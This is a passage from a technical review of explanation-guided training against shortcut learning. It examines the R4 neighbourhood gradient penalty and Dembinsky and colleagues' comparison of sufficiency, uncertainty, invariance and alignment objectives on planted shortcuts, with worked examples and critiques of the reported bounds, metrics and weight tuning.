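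XIGL also includes strategies for choosing which graphs to correct, to save the annotator's time. One selects the graphs whose gradients are concentrated on the fewest nodes, because a network that has learned a simple shortcut may produce such gradients. With corrections for about 100 of the 700 random graphs, this strategy gave the best result for one type of network, 64.0% compared with 58.1% for a random choice. For the other three types, a random choice did better.

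## Penalising the gradient around each example as well as at it

The original gradient penalty constrains a model's slope at the training examples, while perturbation constrains its output around them. Ghitu and colleagues combine the two in R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), which penalises the largest masked gradient within a set distance of each example. Two of the three researchers, Piratla and Wicker, had also worked on the perturbation methods of Heo and colleagues.

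The reason for penalising the gradient around each example is that input gradients are fragile. A change too small to see can completely alter an image's gradient without changing the prediction. A loss that corrects the gradient at one point may therefore have little effect a short distance away.

### The loss and its three approximations

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\; \big\|\, m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

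The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged example. In the second, $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\epsilon$, and the mask $m$ confines it to the irrelevant features. The mask also multiplies the gradient, so the second term does not penalise the gradient with respect to relevant features. With $\epsilon = 0$, the second term reduces to the 2017 penalty at the example itself, but without the square.

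Like the maximum in the perturbation loss of Heo and colleagues, this one is impractical to compute exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

- Random sampling (Rand-R4) draws several random changes under the mask, compares the gradient at each changed copy with the gradient at the original, and keeps the largest difference.
- Adversarial search (Adv-R4) uses projected gradient descent to look for the masked change that makes this difference largest. As printed, the search starts at the example itself, where the difference is zero and gives no direction, so a working version probably starts from a slightly shifted copy.
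- Certified bounds (Cert-R4) use interval arithmetic to compute a range that is sure to contain every possible gradient in the neighbourhood. The penalty is the distance from the example's own gradient to the far end of that range.

Sampling and search can miss the worst point, so they underestimate the maximum, while the certified variant overestimates it.

The certified variant has to carry intervals through the network twice, forwards for the values and backwards for the gradients. For one layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives a forward rule that amounts to

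$$\underline{y}_i = b_i + \sum_j \min\big(W_{ij}\,\underline{x}_j,\; W_{ij}\,\overline{x}_j\big), \qquad \overline{y}_i = b_i + \sum_j \max\big(W_{ij}\,\underline{x}_j,\; W_{ij}\,\overline{x}_j\big)$$

where $i$ is one of the layer's outputs, $j$ runs over its inputs, and the lines below and above mark the lower and upper ends of an interval. Next comes the activation function, usually a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative.

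The network $f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ has a gradient of 0 at $x = 0$, because the ReLU receives −1 and is off. If $x$ can move by 0.25 in either direction, the ReLU's input stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so the gradient stays 0. If $x$ can move by 1, the input ranges from −3 to 1, so the ReLU's slope may be 0 or 1 and the gradient lies between 0 and 6. A point penalty is zero in both cases, but the certified penalty rises to 6 in the second.

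### Size of the gradient and change in the gradient

The loss penalises the size of the masked gradient, but the formulas for all three approximations measure how much the gradient changes. The curve $g(x_2) = (3x_2 - x_2^3)/2$ and the line $h(x_2) = x_2$, which agree on the training data, show why this difference matters. The table describes their gradients at $x_2 = 1$ and within 0.5 of it.

| Model | Gradient at the example | Average gradient nearby | Largest gradient nearby | Largest change in gradient |
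|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0 | −0.125 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| $h$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The point penalty misses $g$ completely, but the neighbourhood penalty detects it because the slope of $g$ is 1.125 at $x_2 = 0.5$ and −1.875 at $x_2 = 1.5$. Averaging the gradient over the neighbourhood, a simpler remedy that Ghitu and colleagues tested, would help little here because the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel.

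Noise of the same size under the mask did not reverse $g$'s prediction, and training on it still favoured $g$ over a model that ignores the shortcut, $x_2$. With the neighbourhood penalty, training favours the model that ignores $x_2$ once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.2, because $g$'s cross-entropy is 0.38 lower and $0.38/1.875$ is about 0.2.

For the straight line, however, the change in gradient is zero, even though the line depends on the shortcut everywhere. A penalty on the change alone is therefore the same for $h$ as for a model that ignores $x_2$. It has to be combined with the point penalty, because the largest gradient nearby is at most the gradient at the example plus the largest change. Ghitu and colleagues say they aim to reduce both quantities at once, but the formulas they print for the approximations contain only the change. Their version for text, described below, uses the size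 of the gradient instead.

The neighbourhood also has to be large enough. A curve that rises only between −0.5 and 0.5 and is flat elsewhere has no slope within 0.5 of either training value. A penalty applied only that close to the examples is therefore zero, even though the output still depends entirely on the shortcut.

### What a small gradient guarantees

Suppose that the size of the masked gradient is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood. The mean value theorem then limits how far the output can move. For a single output and a masked change $v = m\odot\xi$, there is a point $z$ on the straight line between $x$ and $x + v$ at which

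$$f(x+v) - f(x) = \nabla f(z)\cdot v$$

The whole line lies inside the neighbourhood, and $v$ is zero outside the mask, so only the masked part of the gradient counts:

$$|f(x+v) - f(x)| \;\le\; \|m\odot\nabla f(z)\|\,\|v\| \;\le\; \delta\,\epsilon$$

For $g$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is $1.875 \times 0.5 = 0.94$, and the largest actual change is 0.44. The same limit holds for networks with ReLUs, whose slope jumps between values, because the change in output is still the sum of the slopes along the way.

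Here $\epsilon$ is the length of the whole change, whereas the certified variant lets each masked pixel change by $\epsilon$ separately. Changing all 16 pixels of a corner patch by $\epsilon$ gives a total change of length $4\epsilon$, so the limit becomes $4\delta\epsilon$, and it grows further with larger masks.

Ghitu and colleagues state a different limit:

$$|f(x+v) - f(x)| \;\le\; \delta\,\epsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\epsilon\right)$$

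They approximate the function by its slope and curvature, and assume that if the gradient is at most $\delta$, the second derivative is too. This is wrong, and $g$ is a counterexample. Within 0.5 of $x_2 = 1$, its gradient never exceeds 1.875, but its second derivative is $-3x_2$, which has size 3 at $x_2 = 1$ and 4.5 at $x_2 = 1.5$. A function with many small, fast ripples can have a tiny gradient and a very large second derivative.

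The stated limit still holds, because it is looser than $\delta\epsilon$, which needs no assumption about curvature. The error matters more for the paper's argument against the older method of Heo and colleagues, which combines interval bounds on the output with the point penalty. Bounding the output over the whole neighbourhood already covers effects of every order, including curvature, so Ghitu and colleagues are wrong to say that this combination overlooks the extra term $\delta\epsilon^2/2$.

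Their other theoretical argument concerns a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features. If the output moves by at most $\tau$ under masked changes of size $\epsilon$, they show that, for interval bounds on the output, the overall size of the irrelevant weights is at most $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\epsilon$. Their limit for R4 does not grow with $k$. The factor $\sqrt k$ appears only because the proof treats each weight separately. The worst change moves all the irrelevant features together, and accounting for this gives a limit of $\tau/\epsilon$ for any $k$. An imperfect search can still miss that change, so the concern about many irrelevant features is reasonable in practice, though the proof doesn't establish it.

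### Results on six datasets

Three of the datasets have a planted shortcut. Decoy-MNIST is close to the 2017 version. Decoy-DERM applies the same idea to photographs of skin by adding a patch whose colour matches the label in training and is random in the test. In Decoy-IMDB, a set of film reviews, every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random. The other three are the skin-lesion, plant and Salient-ImageNet datasets that Heo and colleagues used.

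The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) with standard deviations. For Salient-ImageNet it gives relative core sensitivity (RCS), where higher is better.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Decoy-IMDB | Skin lesions | Plants | Salient-ImageNet (RCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 48.5 |
| Point penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 64.7 ± 19.7 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 51.6 |
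| Penalty on averaged gradient | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 68.6 ± 25.3 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 | 53.4 |
| Interval bounds on output | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | – | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 | – |
| Bounds and point penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | – | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | – |
| R4, random | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 74.0 ± 5.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 62.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 83.0 ± 12.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 68.5 |
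| R4, certified | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | – | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | – |

On every dataset, some variant of R4 scores best. The certified variant is the most consistent, scoring 9 to 17 points higher than the point penalty wherever it could run. It beats the combination of interval bounds and point penalty by 6 to 8 points on three datasets, but by less than one point on the skin lesions. The random and adversarial variants mostly score close to that combination, sometimes above and sometimes below it.

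The ranking of the variants also changes between datasets. Random sampling, the crudest approximation, was the best method on the skin lesions but gave one of the worst R4 results on the plants. Adversarial search should estimate the maximum better than random sampling, yet it scored 11 points lower on the skin lesions, which suggests that a better estimate is not what improves accuracy.

On the plants, random sampling scored 66.5% on the worse group and 67.2% averaged over both groups, so healthy and diseased leaves had almost the same mean accuracy. But the standard deviation was 29 points for the worse group and only 8 for the average, which is possible only if one group did far better than the other in individual runs, sometimes the healthy leaves and sometimes the diseased ones. The reported 66.5% is therefore probably the lower of the two groups' means over all the runs, and the worse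 group in a typical run would have scored well below that.

The size of the gains depends on the baselines, which vary considerably between papers. In Decoy-MNIST experiments by Ross and colleagues and by Friedrich and colleagues, the point penalty brought overall accuracy back to about the level of networks trained without decoys. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments it reached 92.2% overall, against 97.0% for certified R4, so a better-tuned point penalty might have closed much of the gap. On their harder version of the data, Heo and colleagues list a worst-digit accuracy of only 28.1% for the point penalty in one table. Ghitu and colleagues did not use that version, and they left out the method that had done best on it, which combined adversarial search on the output with the point penalty.

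The omission matters most for Salient-ImageNet and Decoy-IMDB, where the networks were too large for interval bounds and the two gradient penalties were the only guided baselines. On Salient-ImageNet, the combination reached an RCS of 65.0 in the earlier paper, not far below adversarial R4's 68.5. R4 preserved ordinary accuracy better, at 99.1% with the adversarial variant against 95.5% with the point penalty.

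### Words instead of pixels

Decoy-IMDB required a different kind of neighbourhood, because a word can't change by 0.5. Ghitu and colleagues first compile a list of misleading words automatically. The adversarial variant then replaces the listed words in a review one at a time, trying every other word on the list and keeping the replacement with the largest gradient. The loss penalises the gradient at the resulting text.

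A model trained only on labels almost always followed the planted names. Its accuracy was about 50% overall but only 0.1% in the worst group. The adversarial variant raised worst-group accuracy to 83.0%, compared with 64.7% for the point penalty, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the results had spreads of 12 and 20 points.

The guarantee from the mean value theorem doesn't hold for this version, because it requires a small gradient along the whole path between the two inputs, and here the penalty applies only at actual words. If "jonah" and "spielberg" correspond to the values −1 and +1 in the example, $g$ has zero gradient at both and still reverses its output between them. Replacing one name with the other and keeping the label would immediately reveal this failure, but the comparison includes no such baseline.

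### Smoothing and selectivity

A neighbourhood penalty should make the model less sensitive to the masked features without affecting the others. Ghitu and colleagues checked this by using interval arithmetic to calculate how much the gradient could vary in the masked region and in the rest of the image. They call this quantity fragility. The table compares certified R4 with training on labels.

| Dataset | Masked region: labels | Masked region: R4 | Rest of image: labels | Rest of image: R4 |
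|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 497 | 0.93 | 332 | 39 |
| Decoy-DERM | 6,742 | 1.3 | 7,919 | 454 |
| Plants | 4,011 | 89 | 4,411 | 98 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.07 |

With the artificial patches, fragility fell by a factor of hundreds or thousands in the masked region and by much less elsewhere. On the plants it fell by a factor of about 45 both inside and outside the masked region, which looks like uniform smoothing. On the skin lesions it rose in both. So on the photographs with naturally occurring shortcuts, this measure gives almost no sign that certified R4 treated the masked region differently, even though accuracy improved.

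A linear model that depends heavily on the shortcut still has a fragility of zero, because its gradient never varies. Fragility is also biased towards the certified variant, because it is calculated with the same interval bounds that this variant reduces in training. Grad-CAM heatmaps are similarly biased towards a model guided through Grad-CAM.

The point penalty's results on the skin lesions are a clear example of smoothing. Fragility dropped to about 0.002 in both regions, and accuracy averaged over the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this network had learned poorly from every part of the image.

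### Few masks, or less weight decay

Drawing masks is laborious, so Ghitu and colleagues also tested how many are necessary. In their first test, they kept all the training settings fixed and removed more and more masks. Unexpectedly, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. On Decoy-MNIST, the older methods and adversarial R4 depended strongly on the amount of weight decay but not on the share of images with masks. They suspect that weight decay may be what controls reliance on shortcuts in much of the earlier work, or is at least indispensable for controlling it.

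If so, the masks contributed less to the scores in the table than they seem to have. The baseline trained on labels is described as having no regularisation, so the rise from 22.4% to 85.4% on Decoy-MNIST combines the effect of the point penalty with that of weight decay. A baseline trained on labels with well-chosen weight decay would separate the two effects.

Certified R4, by contrast, used no weight decay on Decoy-MNIST, and its accuracy stayed high with few masks but collapsed with none. That collapse is better evidence that the masks mattered than the comparison with other methods is. On Decoy-DERM, accuracy fell slightly for most methods as masks became scarcer.

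In their main test with few masks, Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks they kept. The older methods then deteriorated quickly, while certified R4 was unaffected until no masks were left. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that R4 works with masks on 20% of the training images. That seems right for the certified variant on Decoy-MNIST, but the comparison is unfair to the older methods. They had turned out to depend on weight decay, and with 20% of the masks they had only 20% of it. Certified R4 used no weight decay, so this reduction did not affect it.

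### Corrupted masks

Ghitu and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the masks by moving each one far from the patch, shifting it slightly, shrinking it or enlarging it.

Enlarging the masks reduced R4's accuracy the most, probably because they then also covered relevant features. Shifting or misplacing them reduced accuracy too, especially on Decoy-DERM, where the patches are larger. Shrinking them had little effect. When it is unclear where a shortcut ends, marking too little of it is therefore safer than marking too much, at least with this method and when the shortcut is a patch of uniform colour. In general, Ghitu and colleagues recommend a few accurate masks over many poor ones.

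The misplaced masks also serve as a random-explanation control, though only a partial one, because they could do harm by covering parts of the digit.

With the point penalty and with interval bounds on the output, accuracy fell at nearly the same rate for all four kinds of mask corruption. Ghitu and colleagues attribute this to the dominant role of weight decay. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because corrupting the masks would then have made no difference. Both methods did worse than certified R4 when the masks were shrunken, shifted or misplaced, and slightly better when they were enlarged.

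### Larger networks

The certified variant needs the least computation. It takes the equivalent of two forward and backward passes per example, though passes with intervals can require up to four times as much computation as ordinary ones. Random sampling takes one pass per sample, and the adversarial search takes two per step.

Certified training nevertheless works only for small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the main difficulty is ReLUs whose inputs may be positive or negative, because the method must allow for both possibilities. This didn't affect the bound's accuracy in the small network above, but in a deep network such allowances accumulate until the range of possible gradients is too wide to be useful. According to the same paper, the best recent methods for certified training are still based on interval bounds, so the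 problem isn't specific to R4.

Ghitu and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer for Decoy-MNIST and seven layers for Decoy-DERM. They did not use the certified variant on the 18-layer image network or BERT. Even in small networks, adding or removing layers sharply lowered the certified variant's accuracy. The fragility of the masked gradients stayed close to zero throughout, so a network can satisfy the explanation loss almost perfectly and still classify badly. The random and adversarial variants were less sensitive to changes in size.

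Large models can therefore use only the approximations without a guarantee, and Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that these become less precise when computing power limits them to a few samples or steps.

### Shortcuts outside the mask

In all six datasets, somebody had marked the shortcut and chosen test data that would reveal it. Under those conditions R4 improved worst-group accuracy, and the certified variant did so most reliably. The experiments don't test what happens to a shortcut that nobody marked. In the skin lesion data, for example, the masks cover only the coloured patches, and the test groups depend only on the diagnosis and whether a patch is present. A network that switched from using the patches to using the rulers beside some lesions could still score well.

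Ghitu and colleagues mention earlier evidence that models which rely less on one shortcut may rely more on another. They regard this mainly as a problem with finding and marking shortcuts, not with the training method. That division of labour is reasonable, but it requires the person who draws the masks to find every important shortcut in advance.

Some shortcuts can't be marked. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), on the automatic grading of English learners' speech, points out that gradient penalties need the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model. The length of an answer, for instance, is a property of the whole recording, so a mask over part of the recording can't mark it. Enlarging the neighbourhood around each example doesn't help, because the neighbourhood extends only along features that someone has marked.

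The evidence for R4 also comes from its developers. The later comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues guides the plain gradient at each example and includes no neighbourhood penalty, so it does not test these results.

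## Four objectives tested on three kinds of shortcut

Heo et al. and Ghitu et al. compared gradient penalties with changed inputs mainly by accuracy, on datasets with one marked shortcut each. Dembinsky et al. trained the same two networks with both kinds of objective on three kinds of shortcut, and measured accuracy, reliance, plausibility and faithfulness separately. When the shortcut no longer worked, training on copies that show only the object raised accuracy the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Objectives that constrain the attribution raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points.

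### Clothes on photographs

Each image shows a grey item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of animals and vehicles. The network has to classify the item as one of ten kinds of clothing. The item's size, angle and position vary at random. Because the researchers pasted it in, they have its exact outline, which they use in place of the human rationale.

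They planted three shortcuts, each in its own version of the data:

- Patch: a coloured square in the top left corner, like the markers in some medical images.
- Background: the kind of photograph goes with the kind of clothing, so that most shirts might appear on ships.
- Colour cast: a tint over the whole image, clothing included, as a particular scanner or hospital might produce.

The cue matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One test set keeps the training correlation, and in another the cue is random and matches the label 10% of the time. At the strongest correlation, a network that followed only the cue would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second. A clean version of the dataset has no shortcut. Every version has 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 5,000 images in each test set.

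The two networks are a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are for the ResNet18. The transformer started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve, but showed the same overall pattern.

The four objectives come from VisFIS, Ying and colleagues' method for visual question answering. Sufficiency trains the model on images that show only the object, with the average colour everywhere else. Uncertainty trains the model to give evenly spread probabilities when the object is covered by a circle, which is used because a boot-shaped hole, for example, would reveal the boot. Invariance penalises attribution outside the object, and alignment rewards attribution that matches the object's outline. Both use the input gradient as the guided attribution method. Dembinsky and colleagues tried each objective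 at five weights $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, with five runs per weight and ten runs without guidance, and report medians.

### Accuracy with a random cue

Without guidance, the network learned all three shortcuts. As the correlation increased, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on those with a random cue, most steeply for patches and colour casts.

Guidance helped mainly where the network depended heavily on the shortcut. It made almost no difference on the clean images and little where the correlation was weak. This is some evidence that the gains didn't come from general regularisation or extra training copies, which should have helped on clean images too. But it can't replace a random-explanation control, which the study lacks. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, copies with randomly chosen parts removed produced about a third of the VisFIS gain on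 one dataset. Random deletions would often remove a corner patch as well, so they might account for part of the gain here.

Sufficiency gave the clearest improvement, for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds. A simple calculation shows why it should work better there than against a colour cast. Suppose a network uses only the cue, which matches the label 95% of the time. If it gives the matching class a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its average cross-entropy on ordinary training images is 0.31. In the copies used for sufficiency, a flat colour replaces everything around the object, including the corner patch. The network can then only guess, so its cross-entropy on these copies is at least 2.30. A network that recognises the clothing avoids this increase.

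A shirt cut out of a colour-cast image is still tinted, so a network that relies on the tint can keep its cross-entropy of 0.31 on the cut-out copies, and the sufficiency objective does not push it to change. The copies contain less tinted area, which may explain why sufficiency sometimes helped a little anyway. Invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency on these images, but their gains were small and irregular. They face the same difficulty, since a network can use the tint in the object's pixels while keeping all its attribution inside the outline.

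This calculation also leaves out a weakness of sufficiency on the patch images. The copies never show a shirt next to the patch that belongs to boots, so a network could satisfy both parts of the loss by following the patch when there is one and using the clothing when the surroundings are flat. It would do very well on the copies but fail on test images with a random patch. Copies with a patch from another class would rule this out, as the counterexamples of Teso and Kersting can, but Dembinsky and colleagues did not test such copies. The rise in accuracy with a random cue shows that the networks did not follow this rule completely, but partial use of it could be one reason the gains were modest even with perfect outlines.

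Many of the gains came with lower accuracy on images that keep the training correlation. Viviano and colleagues had also seen this with X-rays. This drop is expected when the shortcut still gives the right answer most of the time.

The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Combining all four objectives improved some of the patch results but often lost the advantage of sufficiency alone, and it caused a larger drop in accuracy where the correlation still held. In Ying and colleagues' original experiments, the combination had performed better than any single objective.

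### The object alone and the shortcut alone

To find out which evidence the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues made two sets of diagnostic images. One shows only the clothing on the average background. The other shows only the shortcut: the patch on the average background, the photograph with the clothing filled in, or the tint on an otherwise empty image. The cue always matches the label in these images, so a network can reach 100%. The difference between the two accuracies is the foreground preference:

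$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

The unguided network relied more on the patch than on the object at every correlation, even when the patch matched only half of the labels. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied more on the object at the weakest correlation, on both about equally at 80%, and more on the shortcut at 95%.

Sufficiency moved the networks towards the object most reliably, again for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The combination also produced large shifts on those images, often by reducing accuracy on the shortcut alone. Uncertainty sometimes lowered that accuracy too, but accuracy on the object tended to fall with it. Invariance and alignment produced smaller, less consistent changes.

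Two of the objectives train on almost the same kinds of image that the diagnostic uses, so these shifts may not reflect a change in what the networks rely on. The object-only picture has the same flat background as the training copies for the sufficiency objective, which gives a network trained on those copies an advantage unrelated to shortcuts. The uncertainty objective trains networks to be unsure when the object is covered, and for the background shortcut those pictures are nearly identical to the shortcut-only ones. A network can learn to be unsure when no clothing is visible and still follow the background when clothing is visible. This may be why the combination's large shifts did not always bring the largest gains in accuracy.

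Foreground preference also measures whether a network can use a cue, which is different from how much the cue affects its predictions when the object is present. Take a two-class model that predicts from the sign of the score $S = 4x_1 + x_2$, where the object $x_1$ and the shortcut $x_2$ are each −1 or +1, or 0 when absent. When both are present, the object determines the prediction because 4 outweighs 1, so the model is always right even with a random cue. When the object is absent, the sign of $x_2$ determines the prediction. The model therefore scores 100% on both diagnostic sets, and its foreground preference is 0, the same as for a model that can use neither the object nor the cue. Images in which the object and cue indicate different classes are a better test, and they make up about 90% of the random-cue test. The accuracy gains on that test are the strongest evidence in the study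 that sufficiency changed the networks' decisions.

### Which heatmaps moved onto the object

The main measure of plausibility is importance mass, the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object. With an irrelevance mask $m$ that is 1 outside the object,

$$\text{IM} = \frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,|A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}$$

Invariance and alignment raised plausibility most. Sufficiency produced smaller gains, and uncertainty produced no consistent ones. These results are for the networks with the best accuracy under a random cue. Choosing the weight for plausibility instead gave more consistent improvements, with the same two objectives ahead. Even small weights changed the guided heatmaps, and larger ones added little. Measures of how well the attribution ranks object pixels above the rest and how much it overlaps with the object's outline showed the same pattern. The overlap improved less,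 since attribution had moved into the object without taking on its shape.

For the input gradient heatmap, the gain under invariance is nearly a direct measure of the training loss. The invariance objective adds up the normalised attribution outside the object. If the normalised values sum to 1, the loss equals $1 - \text{IM}$ for this heatmap, except that training uses the correct class and the test uses the predicted one.

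Dembinsky and colleagues also computed five other attributions. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 64 slightly noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients both improved in much the same way as the plain gradient. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP showed smaller and less consistent improvements. These three methods delete whole areas of the image, so they depend on the network's output far from the training image, where a penalty on the local slope has little effect.

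The curve $g(x_2) = (3x_2 - x_2^3)/2$ from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. At the training value $x_2 = 1$, its gradient is 0, and SmoothGrad gives 0.03 at the study's noise level. Occlusion, which here sets $x_2$ to 0, gives 1. Integrated gradients from a blank image also gives 1, because it sums the slopes along the path to get the full change in output. If guidance had only flattened the networks at the training images, integrated gradients should have given results similar to occlusion's. Its results were instead similar to the plain gradient's, which suggests that guidance changed the slopes over a wider range than a curve like $g$ would require.

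Part of the gap may come from the size of the deleted areas. Occlusion moved a 12-by-12-pixel square across the image, and LIME and SHAP used about 32 areas of similar colour. When an area straddles the edge of a shirt, its score covers both sides, so some attribution falls outside the outline even if the network uses only the shirt.

Ferreira and colleagues found a more pronounced split in sentiment classifiers. The guided attention in the last layer matched the highlights, but attributions for the whole network hardly changed.

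### The decaying degradation score

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with the decaying degradation score (DDS), which they take from Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for the class that the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is right.
2. Replace the 5% of pixels with the highest attribution by the average value, then the next 5%, and so on until nothing is left. After each step $i$, set $M_i$ to 1 if the network still predicts the same class and to 0 if it doesn't.
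3. Start again from the original image and remove pixels in the opposite order, from the lowest attribution to the highest. Record the results as $L_i$.
4. Add up the differences, with most weight on the early steps:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $w_i$ is the weight of step $i$. For LIME and SHAP, each step removes one whole area instead of 5% of the pixels. A faithful heatmap should have $M_i = 0$ and $L_i = 1$ from an early step onwards.

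*Restricting the Flow* (2020) had used the area between two such curves without the weights. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) averages the unweighted score over the steps, which keeps it between −1 and 1. With 20 steps, the weighted sum above can reach about 5.5, and the first five steps account for two thirds of the total weight.

An invented image with four parts (a patch, an object and two pieces of background) shows what earns a good score. Because there are four parts, there are four steps, with weights of 1, 0.42, 0.125 and 0.016. The example assumes that the predicted class changes once the network has lost all the evidence it uses.

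| Evidence the network uses | Heatmap's ranking | $M$ | $L$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | patch, object, background | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.55 |
| Patch only | object, patch, background | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| Patch or object, either is enough | object, patch, background | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 |

The network that uses only the patch gets the top score when its heatmap highlights the patch, and loses most of that score when the heatmap highlights the object instead. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network uses the right evidence.

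Guidance had no consistent effect on this score in the study. Invariance and alignment sometimes improved it for the ResNet18's gradient-based heatmaps. The transformer, whose scores started lower in several settings, improved more often. Sufficiency often lowered the ResNet18's score. In the background setting with the strongest correlation, sufficiency raised both accuracy and foreground preference, but the score fell for all six attribution methods.

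### The strongest patch shortcut

The most instructive case is the ResNet18 trained with all four objectives on patches that match 95% of the labels. Its accuracy rose with a random patch and on the object alone, and fell on the patch alone. The heatmaps also moved substantially towards the clothing. By these measures the network had learned to use the clothing, but the degradation score fell across the attribution methods.

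Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance changed the heatmaps more than it changed the network's behaviour. The unguided network relied on the patch and its heatmaps showed this, which earned a high score. The guided network still reacted to the patch to some extent, but its heatmaps mostly left it out. This is roughly a move from the first row of the table above towards the second.

This is plausible for the heatmaps that guidance had corrected. It is less plausible for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which also scored lower even though no loss had corrected them. It can't explain the background result, because sufficiency doesn't constrain any attribution. A change in how the networks respond to missing pixels would account for both results.

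This could happen in at least three ways. One is that the guided network has a second source of evidence. The test images for this score keep the training correlation, so patch and clothing nearly always agree, and either can support the prediction when the other is missing. The third row of the table describes this situation, in which 0.55 is the best score any ranking can get.

Another possible explanation is that clothes take longer to erase than a patch. If the patch covers less than 5% of the image, a perfect ranking removes it in one step, and the score is close to the maximum of 5.5. If a network instead uses only the clothing and can recognise it until a fifth of the image is gone, a perfect ranking scores about 2.9. The score would then have fallen by almost half because the network had switched to the right evidence.

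Finally, sufficiency trains a network on images that are mostly flat colour, which may make it less sensitive to missing parts in general. Ying and colleagues found support for this when they removed the regions with the highest attribution and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The drop was 47.6 points after training on labels, 26.5 after sufficiency training with human maps, and 22.5 after training with random deletions, so the content of the maps was evidently not the cause. Lower sensitivity to missing parts can't fully explain the newer result, though, because Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added noise to the pixels instead of replacing them.

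Other work gives general reasons for caution. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, argue that a related removal score can mislead when used to compare different models. This matters here because guided and unguided networks are different models. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that deletion tests suffer from distribution shift, because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves treat the score as a measure of what a network reacts to under one kind of change. Their finding that the score can fall while behaviour improves is sound, but it is less clear that the explanations became less faithful.

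### Weights chosen on the shifted test

For their main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose each objective's weight by accuracy on the random-cue test images, the same images on which they report the gains. (An appendix says they tuned on the validation set, which is hard to reconcile with this.) This gives the guided networks an advantage over the baseline, which had no weight to tune.

The size of this advantage depends on how much the runs vary. If single runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of five medians, each over five runs, will be about 0.6 points above the true value even for an objective that has no effect. That is small compared with 4.8 points but not with 1.6. The same selection produced no noteworthy gain on the clean images, so chance alone probably explains little, unless runs vary much more when a strong shortcut is present.

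A greater concern is that few people have test images in which the shortcut is random. When Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on images with the same skew as the training data, one of their best methods did worse than ordinary training. The 4.8 points are closer to what sufficiency can achieve than to what someone would get by choosing the weight without such images.

The comparison may also be unfair to the attribution-constraining objectives, which used only plain gradients. Dembinsky and colleagues chose plain gradients because they had worked best in VisFIS, but that result was for all four objectives combined, and the margin was small. For alignment by itself, Ying and colleagues did better with expected gradients, which average the gradient over points between the input and a baseline. Validation accuracy was 71.8% with expected gradients and 71.0% with plain gradients. In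 their out-of-distribution tests, alignment with expected gradients gained 4.8 points and sufficiency gained 4.1. Dembinsky and colleagues found the reverse order, and the attribution method they guided may be part of the reason.

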